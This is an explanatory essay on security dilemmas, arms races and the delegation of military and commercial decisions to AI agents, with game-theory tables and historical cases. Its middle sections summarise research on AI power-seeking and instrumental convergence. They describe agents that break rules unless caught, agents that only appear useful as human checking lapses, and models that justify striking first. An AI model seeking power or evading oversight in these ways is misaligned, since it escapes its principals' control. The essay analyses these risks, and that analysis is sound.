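# Security dilemmas and arms races when AI agents make the decisions

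## What a security dilemma is, and what it means for AI agents to decide

A security dilemma arises when one side's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond and all may end up worse off. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since the early 1950s to explain how governments that mostly want to be left alone end up armed and afraid of each other. They had human leaders in mind. The newer question is whether the explanation still holds when AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on the world with little supervision) make the main military and economic decisions.

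Norland and Sudland are imaginary neighbouring states, and neither wants a war. Each has radars, interceptor missiles and duty officers who judge whether a dot on a screen is an airliner or a bomber. Each government is now deciding whether to let an AI agent command its air defences. Norland would be its agent's principal, which is the state, firm or person on whose behalf an agent acts. Handing over the decision is called delegation. Delegation is attractive because an agent could match two hundred incoming drones to interceptors while an officer was still reading the first alert.

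The same purchase worries Sudland's government, because if Norland can shoot down anything Sudland launches, Norland can attack without fearing retaliation. So Sudland orders its own agent and more missiles, which gives Norland's planners, who meant no harm, reason to worry too. If both sides build up military power unusually fast, each in response to the other, they are in an arms race. If the agents are also good at finding and destroying launchers, a side gains by attacking before the other does. This first-strike advantage makes every quarrel between the two governments more dangerous. The duty officers used to provide a firebreak, a pause or threshold at which someone can halt escalation, and delegating their decisions to agents may remove it.

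The obvious solution is for the two states to promise each other to keep the officers in charge, but nobody stands above them to enforce the promise. Scholars call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, which in this sense doesn't mean chaos. Real governments face the same problem with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument on such weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the United Nations. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites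 Reuters. Even if the two states signed a treaty, today's government in Norland could not bind the next one. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The term "security dilemma" comes from John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz traced the dilemma to groups living side by side without any higher unity over them. Each group has to worry about attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst, even if no group is greedy or angry. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

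The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar but bleaker idea at the same time. According to *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Butterfield argued in 1951 that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion. The difference in emphasis matters a good deal for AI agents, because replacing ministers with software changes little if the arrangement causes the trouble, but if suspicion causes it, much depends on whether the software is suspicious too.

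*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the idea the form most people now use. It compares states with householders. Someone who puts bars on the windows and avoids dark streets alarms only burglars. Britain, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the Admiralty intended. Jervis used the term "spiral model" for the process that follows. As *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) summarizes the model, states that seek only security can still fuel competition and damage their relations.

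The argument depends heavily on the condition that states "seek only security", as Jervis knew. Restraint does not solve the problem when a rival wants conquest. Jervis thought that the British of the 1930s, with the origins of the First World War on their minds, mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances, and that the policy they based on this mistake helped to destroy Europe.

### Four situations

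Jervis argued that whether the dilemma is severe or hardly matters depends on two variables. The first, the offence-defence balance, is whether the same effort achieves more in attack or in defence. The second, distinguishability, is whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

The balance affects both spending and timing. Suppose Norland adds 100 missiles that could be used in an attack, and Sudland needs only 50 interceptors to feel as safe as before. Norland responds with 25 more weapons, Sudland with about 12, and the build-up levels off at around 200 weapons in all. If instead each side needs one and a half weapons to offset each new one, the additions grow from 100 to 150 to 225 and keep growing. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races describe reactions of this kind in general form. Timing is the separate matter of whether, with the forces already in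 place, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack, which governs how a crisis goes once it has begun.

Put together, the two variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what one has. | The dilemma operates, but weakly. Each side gains more safety from its own arms than it takes from its rival. |
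| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can pay. A state that arms for attack gives warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

Jervis thought that weak but real dilemmas, in the top right, describe most of history, because fortifications usually help the defender but the armies behind them can still attack. Europe's leaders before 1914 believed that offence had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved as people do in the top left. Their belief about the balance was enough to produce mobilisation races, though Jervis held that the world of that decade would have been doubly stable if they had understood their own technology.

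There are two reasons to doubt that air-defence agents belong in the bottom right, even though interceptors only shoot things down. First, Jervis observed that defences can be threatening between nuclear powers. Each side is restrained by the other's ability to destroy its cities, so a state that can protect its own cities is free to threaten everyone else's. The second reason is specific to software. Sudland can count Norland's missile batteries from orbit, but it cannot see the instructions of the agent that commands them, and an agent able to coordinate two hundred interceptors may also be able to coordinate a strike. Nobody has settled whether military AI favours offence or defence. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect small wars to speed up military AI competition, but they say that whether this makes great-power war more likely depends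 partly on the answer.

### Two games with numbers

Whether Norland and Sudland can stay out of a race also depends on how their governments rank the possible outcomes. Jervis used two standard games to show how much this ranking matters. In both, each side either restrains itself (the officers keep command) or delegates (the agent takes over), without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, Norland's payoff comes first.

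The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | Sudland restrains itself | Sudland delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Norland delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Sudland holds back, Norland gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If Sudland delegates, Norland gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. Delegating is better by one point in either case, so even a government certain that its neighbour will hold back should delegate. Both governments can work this out, so both delegate and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

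Officials do reason this way. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if Russia built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone, so the memorandum favoured building. As Jervis remarks, it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which would have saved both sides their money.

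Repetition can make restraint the better choice. Suppose each side holds back until the other delegates, then delegates in every later round, and the chance of another round is always *d*. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Delegating first yields 4 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is therefore at least as good whenever *d* is at least one third. This calculation assumes that each side can see when the other has delegated, and that whoever loses a round survives to the next. Software makes the first assumption doubtful, and a government that fears a disarming first strike can't count on the second.

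In the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters who stay at their posts together catch a stag, and any one of them can run off after a rabbit and spoil it for the rest. The same four outcomes now have different values:

| | Sudland restrains itself | Sudland delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Norland delegates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so the only reason to delegate is fear that the other side will. Let *p* be the probability that Sudland restrains itself. Norland's expected payoff is then 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from delegating. The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. Norland should hold back if *p* is higher than that and delegate if it is lower.

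How confident Norland must be that its rival will show restraint depends on how badly Norland would fare if it restrained itself alone. If lone restraint is worth 1 instead of 0, because Norland could survive the mistake and catch up, it needs to be only 50% confident. If lone restraint is worth −4, it needs to be about 86% confident. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else, and he found it in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

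Delegating defence to AI agents is a prisoner's dilemma if an officer-run defence loses to an agent-run one and a lone delegator gains a decisive edge. If the agents are unreliable enough to occasionally shoot down an airliner, delegating may be worthwhile only when the rival does it too, which makes the situation a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement over delegation is about which of these games applies. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of test scenarios for AI models, treat a contest over autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. When they had an AI model sort published AI risks by type of game, the 604 risks that involved several strategic actors fitted an average of three games each. They had told the model to be inclusive, so the figure shows that several readings are plausible, not that they are equally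 good.

### Four degrees of delegation

"Letting AI decide" can mean very different things. At the least, an agent gives advice. In its AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) planned for agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes the more modest product that followed, whose agents scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds but do not select or strike targets themselves. The commercial equivalent is a program that suggests tomorrow's milk price to a supermarket manager.

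A further step is to let the agent act once a person approves. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. In the supermarket, the agent prepares the new prices, and they take effect only when the manager clicks to approve them.

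At the next degree of delegation, an AI agent acts and no human can veto the action. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports, citing a newspaper investigation, that operators steered the drone towards the station and its onboard AI then chose the specific target, probably propane tanks. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy air-defence radars without further instruction. A supermarket reaches this degree when its agent changes thousands of prices overnight and nobody can stop a change before shoppers pay the new price. Two rival chains with such agents might drift into tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Mutual restraint between rivals can therefore harm others, in this case shoppers.

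At the last degree, the agent chooses the aims. Suppose Norland's government tells its agent only to keep the country safe. The agent decides whether that means shooting down whatever crosses the border, wrecking Sudland's launchers before they can fire, or proposing a truce. Or suppose the owners of the supermarket chain ask their agent to make the business prosper, and it decides to stop competing on price and buy up the chain's suppliers.

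For the security dilemma, an AI agent is the main decision-maker when no one can veto its actions or when it chooses the aims. The scale of the decision also matters. The drone in Zaporizhzhia chose what to hit at one petrol station, but people had chosen the war, the city and the station. An agent with the same freedom over Norland's whole air defence could start a war.

Military writers usually describe this in terms of the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person does neither. The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates "out of the loop" with the Pentagon's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It adds that international forums have no agreed definition of such weapons.

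The terms are useful, but the middle category is hard to apply. An officer who supervises an air-defence agent can, in principle, veto its decisions. If the interceptors launch four seconds after detection, the officer has little chance to do so, and it makes more sense to class the agent as acting without a veto. Contributors to War on the Rocks suggest dropping the loop language for a related reason: they think it falsely implies that someone is always watching.

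A single weapon can also fit all three descriptions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites an account of a system that runs with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers. This makes distinguishability worse, because Sudland may know exactly which system Norland has bought and still not know who or what will decide to fire it. The Pentagon's categories also describe weapons, and according to Just Security's article, they have no clear place for agents that plan and carry out many-step operations across a whole command.

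### Five views

There are five competing views of how delegation affects rivalry. The first is that fear of falling behind drives adoption whether the competitors are humans or AI agents. It extends an argument that McIntosh (2010) made in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* about augmented humans, who still make the decisions but whose abilities are raised by drugs, implants, genetic change or close coupling to machines. The second is that taking people out makes rivalry faster and harder to stop, because human slowness and hesitation kept it in check. The third, more hopeful view is that AI agents could make and keep agreements that people cannot, for instance by letting a rival inspect how they will decide, which would ease the commitment problem. The fourth is that the agents' own goals will become the main danger, so that Norland would have more to fear from its own agent than from Sudland.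 The fifth is that people will go on deciding, since few of the most important decisions have been delegated so far and armed forces want weapons they can predict. On this view, "arms race" is also the wrong name for what governments and firms are doing with AI.

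## The view that the logic carries over from augmented humans to AI agents

In 2010 McIntosh complained that enthusiasts for human enhancement and their critics were both ignoring competition. Enthusiasts worried about accidents and critics about human dignity, but neither group thought much about how competitors could each behave sensibly and still cause a disaster. If McIntosh was right, and the reasoning doesn't depend on the competitors being people, it should apply to AI agents too.

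### McIntosh's argument

McIntosh first argues that enhancement would spread even without a war in sight, because armies want better soldiers. One programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, looked for drugs and training that would let a soldier keep thinking clearly for at least 96 hours without sleep, and perhaps for more than a week. McIntosh sees few natural stopping points beyond this. An army might reasonably want to mute the deep inhibition most people have against killing, for example. If the treatment turned out to be irreversible, the state might be too afraid to ever send those soldiers home.

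Firms face the same pressure commercially. A drug company that refused to sell an enhancement would lose business to one that agreed, and McIntosh expects a ban to push the trade underground, as the American war on drugs did. Individuals would want enhancements because being stronger and sharper feels good, and few parents want their child to be the only unenhanced one in the class. If a government guaranteed every child a minimum level of enhancement, richer parents would pay for more, and other voters would then demand a higher minimum.

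The fear of surprise turns this into a security dilemma. A government can't see everything in a rival's laboratories, so it has reason to act as if the worst were happening there. Countries might compete as tax havens do, by offering researchers looser rules.

McIntosh notes that a society could also use the same technologies to make its members more cooperative and less aggressive, and that the world might be better if every society did. But whoever declined would have an advantage over the rest ("In a world of sheep, the wolves rule"), and those who are already aggressive are unlikely to take part.

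McIntosh thinks regulation is virtually certain to fail. Governments disagree about what to forbid (a 2004 survey of stem-cell rules in thirty countries found no two alike), inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and the tools would spread to small laboratories and hobbyists, as computers did. This is the weakest step in the argument. By McIntosh's own account, the superpowers built routines to control their arsenals and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so their efforts were far from a failure. McIntosh's reasons support the claim that regulation would be incomplete, but incomplete regulation can still slow an arms race.

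The last claim is that politics would continue even if its actors no longer had human form. McIntosh's first reason is that independent actors would still compete, whatever their bodies were made of. The second is that posthumans, "whether biological, or electronic", would carry traces of their human ancestors. Only the first reason applies to AI agents without further argument.

### Enhancement races since 2010

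Analysts now reason much as McIntosh expected. In *Augmentation Nation*, Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) describe the American effort as fragmented and the Chinese one as quick to turn civilian discoveries to military use. They want the United States to spend more on neural interfaces, exoskeletons and gene therapies while agreeing on ethical limits with its allies, and they warn that "delay is decline". Chinese planners reading the same document could conclude that China should speed up its own work.

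There is decent evidence that the fear of falling behind in human enhancement exists, but much less that it has produced enhanced armies. In *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, Favaro and Schwarz (2022) asked whether states were already racing to enhance their people. They thought such a race perhaps inevitable but warned against the hype. Even Davis and colleagues discuss Chinese units with edited genes only as a possibility.

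Klerx (2025), in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, tried to put the race into mathematical form. Two powers each have a budget of 1 per period, which they can divide between AI and human enhancement. What they spend adds to their capability in each field. In the one-period version, each power's payoff is

U = α · 1[AI lead > Δ₁] + β · 1[enhancement lead > Δ₂] − C

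Each bracketed term equals 1 if the power's lead over its rival exceeds the threshold Δ and 0 otherwise. The prizes for a decisive lead are α in AI and β in enhancement, and C is the cost of the effort. Klerx suggests that both sides may over-invest, as in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a judgement, not a derived result, because the paper discusses possible equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning alone) but never solves for one.

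Some simple numbers show what the judgement depends on. Suppose Norland and Sudland can each spend their whole budget on AI, at a cost of 4, or spend nothing, and a decisive lead is worth 10. If both spend, neither gets ahead. Norland's payoffs are:

| | Klerx's formula | Adding a loss of 10 for falling decisively behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither spends** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only Norland spends** | 6 | 6 |
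| **Only Sudland spends** | 0 | −10 |
| **Both spend** | −4 | −4 |

Under Klerx's formula, Norland should stay out if Sudland spends, because staying out yields 0 and spending yields −4. The formula represents ambition but not fear, because a power loses nothing by being dominated. If falling behind instead means a loss of 10, Norland should spend whether or not Sudland does. Both powers then end up with −4, when they could have had 0 by staying out. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the powers fear loss, and whether an AI agent does is one of the hardest questions in extending McIntosh's argument.

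Unlike McIntosh, Klerx points out that AI and enhancement compete for the same money. The two may also help each other, for instance if AI speeds up drug discovery or enhanced scientists speed up AI research. But a ministry with a fixed budget still has to decide whether to spend its next million on enhancing an officer or on software that might replace the officer.

### The structural case

The structural realist Kenneth Waltz explained rivalry between states by anarchy rather than by human nature. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes his theory as holding that states with similar relative capabilities should behave similarly whoever leads them. If replacing one prime minister with another changes little about how a state behaves, replacing one with an AI agent might also change little.

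The theory needs to assume that states want to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which analyzes a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), states this assumption openly. It also assumes that governments are reasonably rational and know what is at stake. Few people would object to these assumptions about a human government. But an AI agent has no children and no homeland, so anyone applying the theory to AI agents has to explain why they would care about surviving or growing stronger.

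Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, offered an explanation that doesn't rely on instinct. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has plenty of resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because advanced systems would have them unless designers deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones.

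A simple case shows the mathematics behind the thesis. Suppose an agent can take a path that leaves two outcomes open or a path that leads only to a third. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should consider each outcome equally likely to be its favourite, and so should expect it to take the first path with a probability of two in three. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) works out a general version and finds some truth in the thesis, but also a limit. If each path leaves two different outcomes open, the observer can't say which gives the agent more power without knowing what it wants. Many real choices are like this. For example, whether a truce or a bigger arsenal leaves Norland with more power depends on what Norland wants to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since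 an agent that can bring about any outcome can satisfy any goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gives agents randomly chosen desires and finds that they lean towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. The second leaning could make an air-defence agent patient during a false alarm, or eager to destroy Sudland's launchers while it still can.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power may be useful to many agents but denies that they will therefore pursue it. He notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He mainly argues against the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The security dilemma requires much less. It is enough that the agent commanding Norland's defences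 prefers more interceptors to fewer and tries to keep its launchers intact, and Norland's government would ask it to do both.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that agents reason about power. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet these conditions. Hendrycks imagines a company whose agent has run good advertising campaigns for a year. The managers stop checking its work, then let it spend money, and eventually let it hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate in this way fall behind their competitors. Agents told never to break the law also tend to lose to agents told only to avoid getting caught, because the less scrupulous agents have more options.

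The argument explains well why people might hand over control, but it is less convincing about what the agents will be like. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts a system that leaves many people jobless as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. By that standard much successful software is selfish, yet most of it doesn't seek power. Buyers also choose which agents to copy, as breeders choose dogs, and breeding made dogs tamer than wolves. Hendrycks answers that selection also rewards agents that only look useful, and that buyers know less about what they are choosing as they stop checking.

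Some early evidence also counts against treating leaders as interchangeable. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, the same starting conditions led to very different outcomes depending on which AI models were playing.

### Which premises depend on people

McIntosh's argument has five premises: nobody can enforce agreements, rivals can't be sure of each other's intentions, being ahead matters, whoever adopts a technology keeps the gain, and whoever makes the decisions fears losing.

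The lack of an enforcer doesn't depend on human nature. Norland and Sudland have no common government whether ministers or agents run their defences. This premise fits firms less well, as was already true in McIntosh's version, because a supermarket chain can sue a rival that breaks a contract and a regulator can fine them both. Firms lack an enforcer only where the law is weak or doesn't reach across a border.

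Uncertainty about intentions also carries over, and it may be worse with AI agents. Sudland's analysts can study a Norland general's career for thirty years and form a fair idea of what she would do in a crisis. Norland's engineers could alter an agent overnight without any outward sign, so an accurate assessment might be worthless a day later. Augmented officers change too, but treating and training them would take Norland months or years. Norland might reduce the uncertainty by letting Sudland inspect the agent.

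Relative advantage matters at least as much with agents as with augmented soldiers, because agents are so easy to copy. Hendrycks notes that people need nine months and about twenty years of upbringing to produce a new adult, while a computer can duplicate an AI system exactly and as often as the hardware allows. If Norland develops a better agent, every battery in the country can have it within a day, so Sudland has less time to respond and more reason to act early. However, a spy can steal an agent by copying a file, which is impossible with a thousand augmented pilots. Leads in AI may therefore be bigger but shorter than leads in enhancement, which is worrying if it tempts the leader to use an advantage before it disappears.

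The premise that the adopter keeps the gain is the one that depends most on the decision-makers being human. A pilot who takes a drug to stay awake is both the adopter and the decider. She flies better, and she still wants to go home to the same family. With an AI agent, Norland's government adopts the technology but the agent makes the decisions, so Norland benefits only if the agent does what Norland wants. McIntosh noted this about machine intelligence, where early adopters have the advantage only while they can control their machines. Augmentation has a milder form of the problem, since an army that mutes its soldiers' inhibition against killing may come to fear them.

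This changes the game between the two governments. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, Norland gets 4 if it alone delegates, 3 if neither side does, 1 if both do and 0 if only Sudland does. Suppose that Norland's agent serves it with probability *q* and otherwise does enough damage to leave Norland at −6, whatever Sudland does. If Sudland doesn't delegate, Norland's expected payoff from delegating is 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is more than the 3 it gets by not delegating only if *q* is above 0.9. If Sudland delegates, Norland's expected payoff from delegating is *q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is more than the 0 it gets by not delegating only if *q* is above about 0.86.

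If both governments face these odds, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma when their agents are more than 90% reliable. Below about 86%, each should keep its officers in command whatever the other does, and there is no race. Between the two figures they are in a stag hunt, where each should delegate only if it expects the other to. An unreliable agent can therefore make peace easier, provided the governments know how unreliable it is. If Norland's ministry believes its agent is 95% reliable when the real figure is 80%, it will delegate, and so will Sudland if it makes the same mistake. Each then has an expected payoff of −0.4, which is worse than if it had held back alone. A ministry that is afraid of falling behind is also likely to overestimate its own agent's reliability.

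The last premise is that the decider fears loss, which could mean that it dreads dying or only that it has a reason to survive. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war*, an opinion piece, argues that the human desire for survival opens the way to diplomacy and that AI has no such instinct. This is compatible with Omohundro and Bostrom's view that agents have a reason to survive, because an agent can have that reason without dreading death. If Norland keeps backups, its agent could lose a thousand copies and have no cause for alarm as long as one remaining copy can finish the job.

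Governments arm because they expect to suffer if they fall behind, and this fear will still shape decisions they delegate to AI agents. Norland's ministers will tell their agent that losing territory is very bad, which amounts to setting the −10 in the table above, and the agent will plan accordingly. AI models can reason this way. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), some justified striking first as a precaution. But people also hesitate to start wars because they and their families may die in them. Generals have this fear without being told to, but it is doubtful whether instructions can give it to an agent. Delegation may therefore remove some of the restraint on starting wars while leaving the motive to arm.

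McIntosh's second reason for expecting politics to survive is that posthumans will carry traces of us. Today's language models do inherit something from us, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. But they may inherit scruples as well as rivalries, and they can write about the fear of death without having it. To fill the gap, this argument needs evidence about how particular agents behave, which a theory of anarchy cannot provide.

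### Chess teams and the pressure to replace people

Competition may leave fewer humans in important jobs, rather than producing the better humans McIntosh expected, because a state under pressure wants good decisions and has no special reason to get them from a person. Chess is the best-known example of how this can happen.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which searched 200 million moves a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match finished 3–3, so the machines seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had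 machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone. People who want to keep humans involved in other kinds of work have cited the result ever since.

The chess evidence for teams of humans and computers has weakened. AlphaZero, which Hendrycks uses to show how far the field had moved since Deep Blue, learned chess in the 2010s from the rules alone, by playing against itself. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat any world champion. Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a continuing test of mixed teams, because players have days to think and many events allow computers. The players still choose openings and decide which lines deserve more computing time. But nearly all games at the top level are draws, so any human contribution is barely visible in the results.

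A human partner helps only when the person and the machine disagree, the person is right, and the team can tell who is right. Suppose they disagree about ten moves in a game and the person is right about three. A disciplined team that can pick out those three will beat the machine alone, which is roughly what happened in 2005. If the machine improves until the person is right in only one of a thousand disagreements, finding that one takes more skill than the person has, and the team does best if the person stops interfering. Hendrycks expects this to happen in most fields, and compares a group of AIs and humans to a jury of adults and toddlers.

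Armies may also find machines easier to get than enhanced soldiers. The appendix to McIntosh's paper collects forecasts from American conferences on enhancement technology, whose participants expected combat vehicles without crews by 2020 but soldiers who control weapons by thought only by 2045. If that order is roughly right, an army that wants faster reactions can buy autonomous machines long before it can enhance its soldiers. In Klerx's terms, it would then move its budget from enhancement to AI.

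War differs from chess in ways that favour people. Chess has fixed rules, no hidden pieces and an undisputed result, and a computer can practise millions of games. Norland has very few real wars to learn from, and Sudland can do things that no rulebook lists. A team of people and machines might therefore outperform machines alone for decades in war, compared with perhaps ten or fifteen years in chess. Favaro and Schwarz report that advocates of military enhancement believe future wars will be won by whoever combines people and machines best. The chess record suggests that they could be right for a time but wrong in the long run.

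A machine may also take over the decision while a person remains nominally in charge. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Favaro and Schwarz ask what he would have done if an implant had sent the warning straight to his brain. They suspect he might not have been able to tell the system's conclusion from his own.

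## The view that removing people makes rivalry faster and harder to stop

The second view is that the time people need to act has kept many quarrels from becoming wars, and that rivals who hand decisions to AI agents will lose this delay. An implant might have removed Petrov's doubts, but he would still have needed time to act. Altmann and Sauer (2017) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

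Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war". Michael Horowitz's article "When Speed Kills" (2019) examines the greater speed and reduced human control of such weapons, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020), James Johnson worries about how faster conventional war would affect nuclear forces. Together they describe four mechanisms: a side delegates because its rival is faster, two systems interact in ways nobody planned, the pauses in which people can halt escalation disappear, and striking first becomes more advantageous. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

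### Keeping up with a faster rival

A drone that an operator flies by radio has to send back a picture and wait for an order. The transmission can take a few seconds, and the operator can take a few minutes to decide. If Sudland's drones make their own decisions while Norland's wait for operators, Sudland's will win fights that Norland's could have won with quicker orders. Sudland's drones also have no radio link for Norland to jam or hijack. Norland therefore has two good military reasons to stop using operators.

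In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that this could become an arms race in speed, in which armies automate even though they are uncomfortable with it. He liked the idea of a speed limit on war but didn't know how anyone would apply one.

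Armies can also end up delegating decisions to AI without choosing to. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where he works, Scharre expects drone swarms to change direction too quickly for human defenders to follow. He predicts that defenders will respond with more autonomous systems, which they will be unable to supervise and will have to trust. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) predicts that officers with a veto will come to approve decisions without real scrutiny, partly because people tend to trust machines.

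However, armies also want weapons that work, which counters the pressure to automate. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but the automation had left them unsure what the system was doing. CNAS recounts that after the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Kempkey and colleagues similarly expect that in smaller wars, armies under pressure will field less controllable AI only if the gain in speed and capability heavily outweighs their preference for predictable weapons.

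Delegation should therefore come first where seconds decide the outcome, and it has. Warships have had automated modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s. It is much less clear that the pressure to delegate will reach a general planning next month's offensive. Scharre himself thinks it could take decades for the pace of war to outrun human control on a large scale. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denied that an AI arms race existed, though he still counted faster war among the risks.

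### Flash war

Two agents that each work well alone can behave badly together. Norland can test its air-defence agent against its own drones or its best guess at Sudland's software, but not against the actual software, because Sudland keeps it secret and may change it overnight.

Altmann and Sauer imagine swarms from two countries, Norland and Sudland, facing each other at close range during a political crisis. Each swarm's software must react to signs of attack within a split second or risk losing the swarm. The sun glints off a wing, and Norland's software mistakes the flash for a rocket flame and fires. Sudland's software correctly detects this attack and fires back, so a single error has started an exchange of fire without a decision by either government.

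Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that machines escalate too quickly for people to stop. The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading programs drive prices down before people can step in. In a less alarming example from 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody had bought a copy by the time one of the sellers noticed and intervened.

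Analogies like these show that software can get out of control this way, but not that armies would let it. Automated air defences are decades old, but armies have seldom used their automated modes in combat, so there is very little record of two such systems fighting each other. Cyber weapons are a closer military comparison. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, though its built-in safeguards kept it from doing damage there. Russia's NotPetya worm, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond Ukraine in 2017 and cost the world $10 billion, according to CNAS. Both weapons spread further than their makers intended, but neither case involved two weapons triggering each other's attacks, which a flash war requires.

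People may also be better at following vague orders. A commander can tell a lieutenant to defend himself without starting a war, and trust him to work out what that means in a given situation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre doubted that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he said they might. Even if the agents on both sides understood this order perfectly, they could still disagree about who fired first.

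### Ten days or ten seconds

Speed matters even when it doesn't make either side more aggressive, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each side answers every blow with one *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.8, the blows get smaller, and their total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 times the first. If *k* is 1.2, the eleventh blow is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 times the first, and the first eleven total about 32 times the first.

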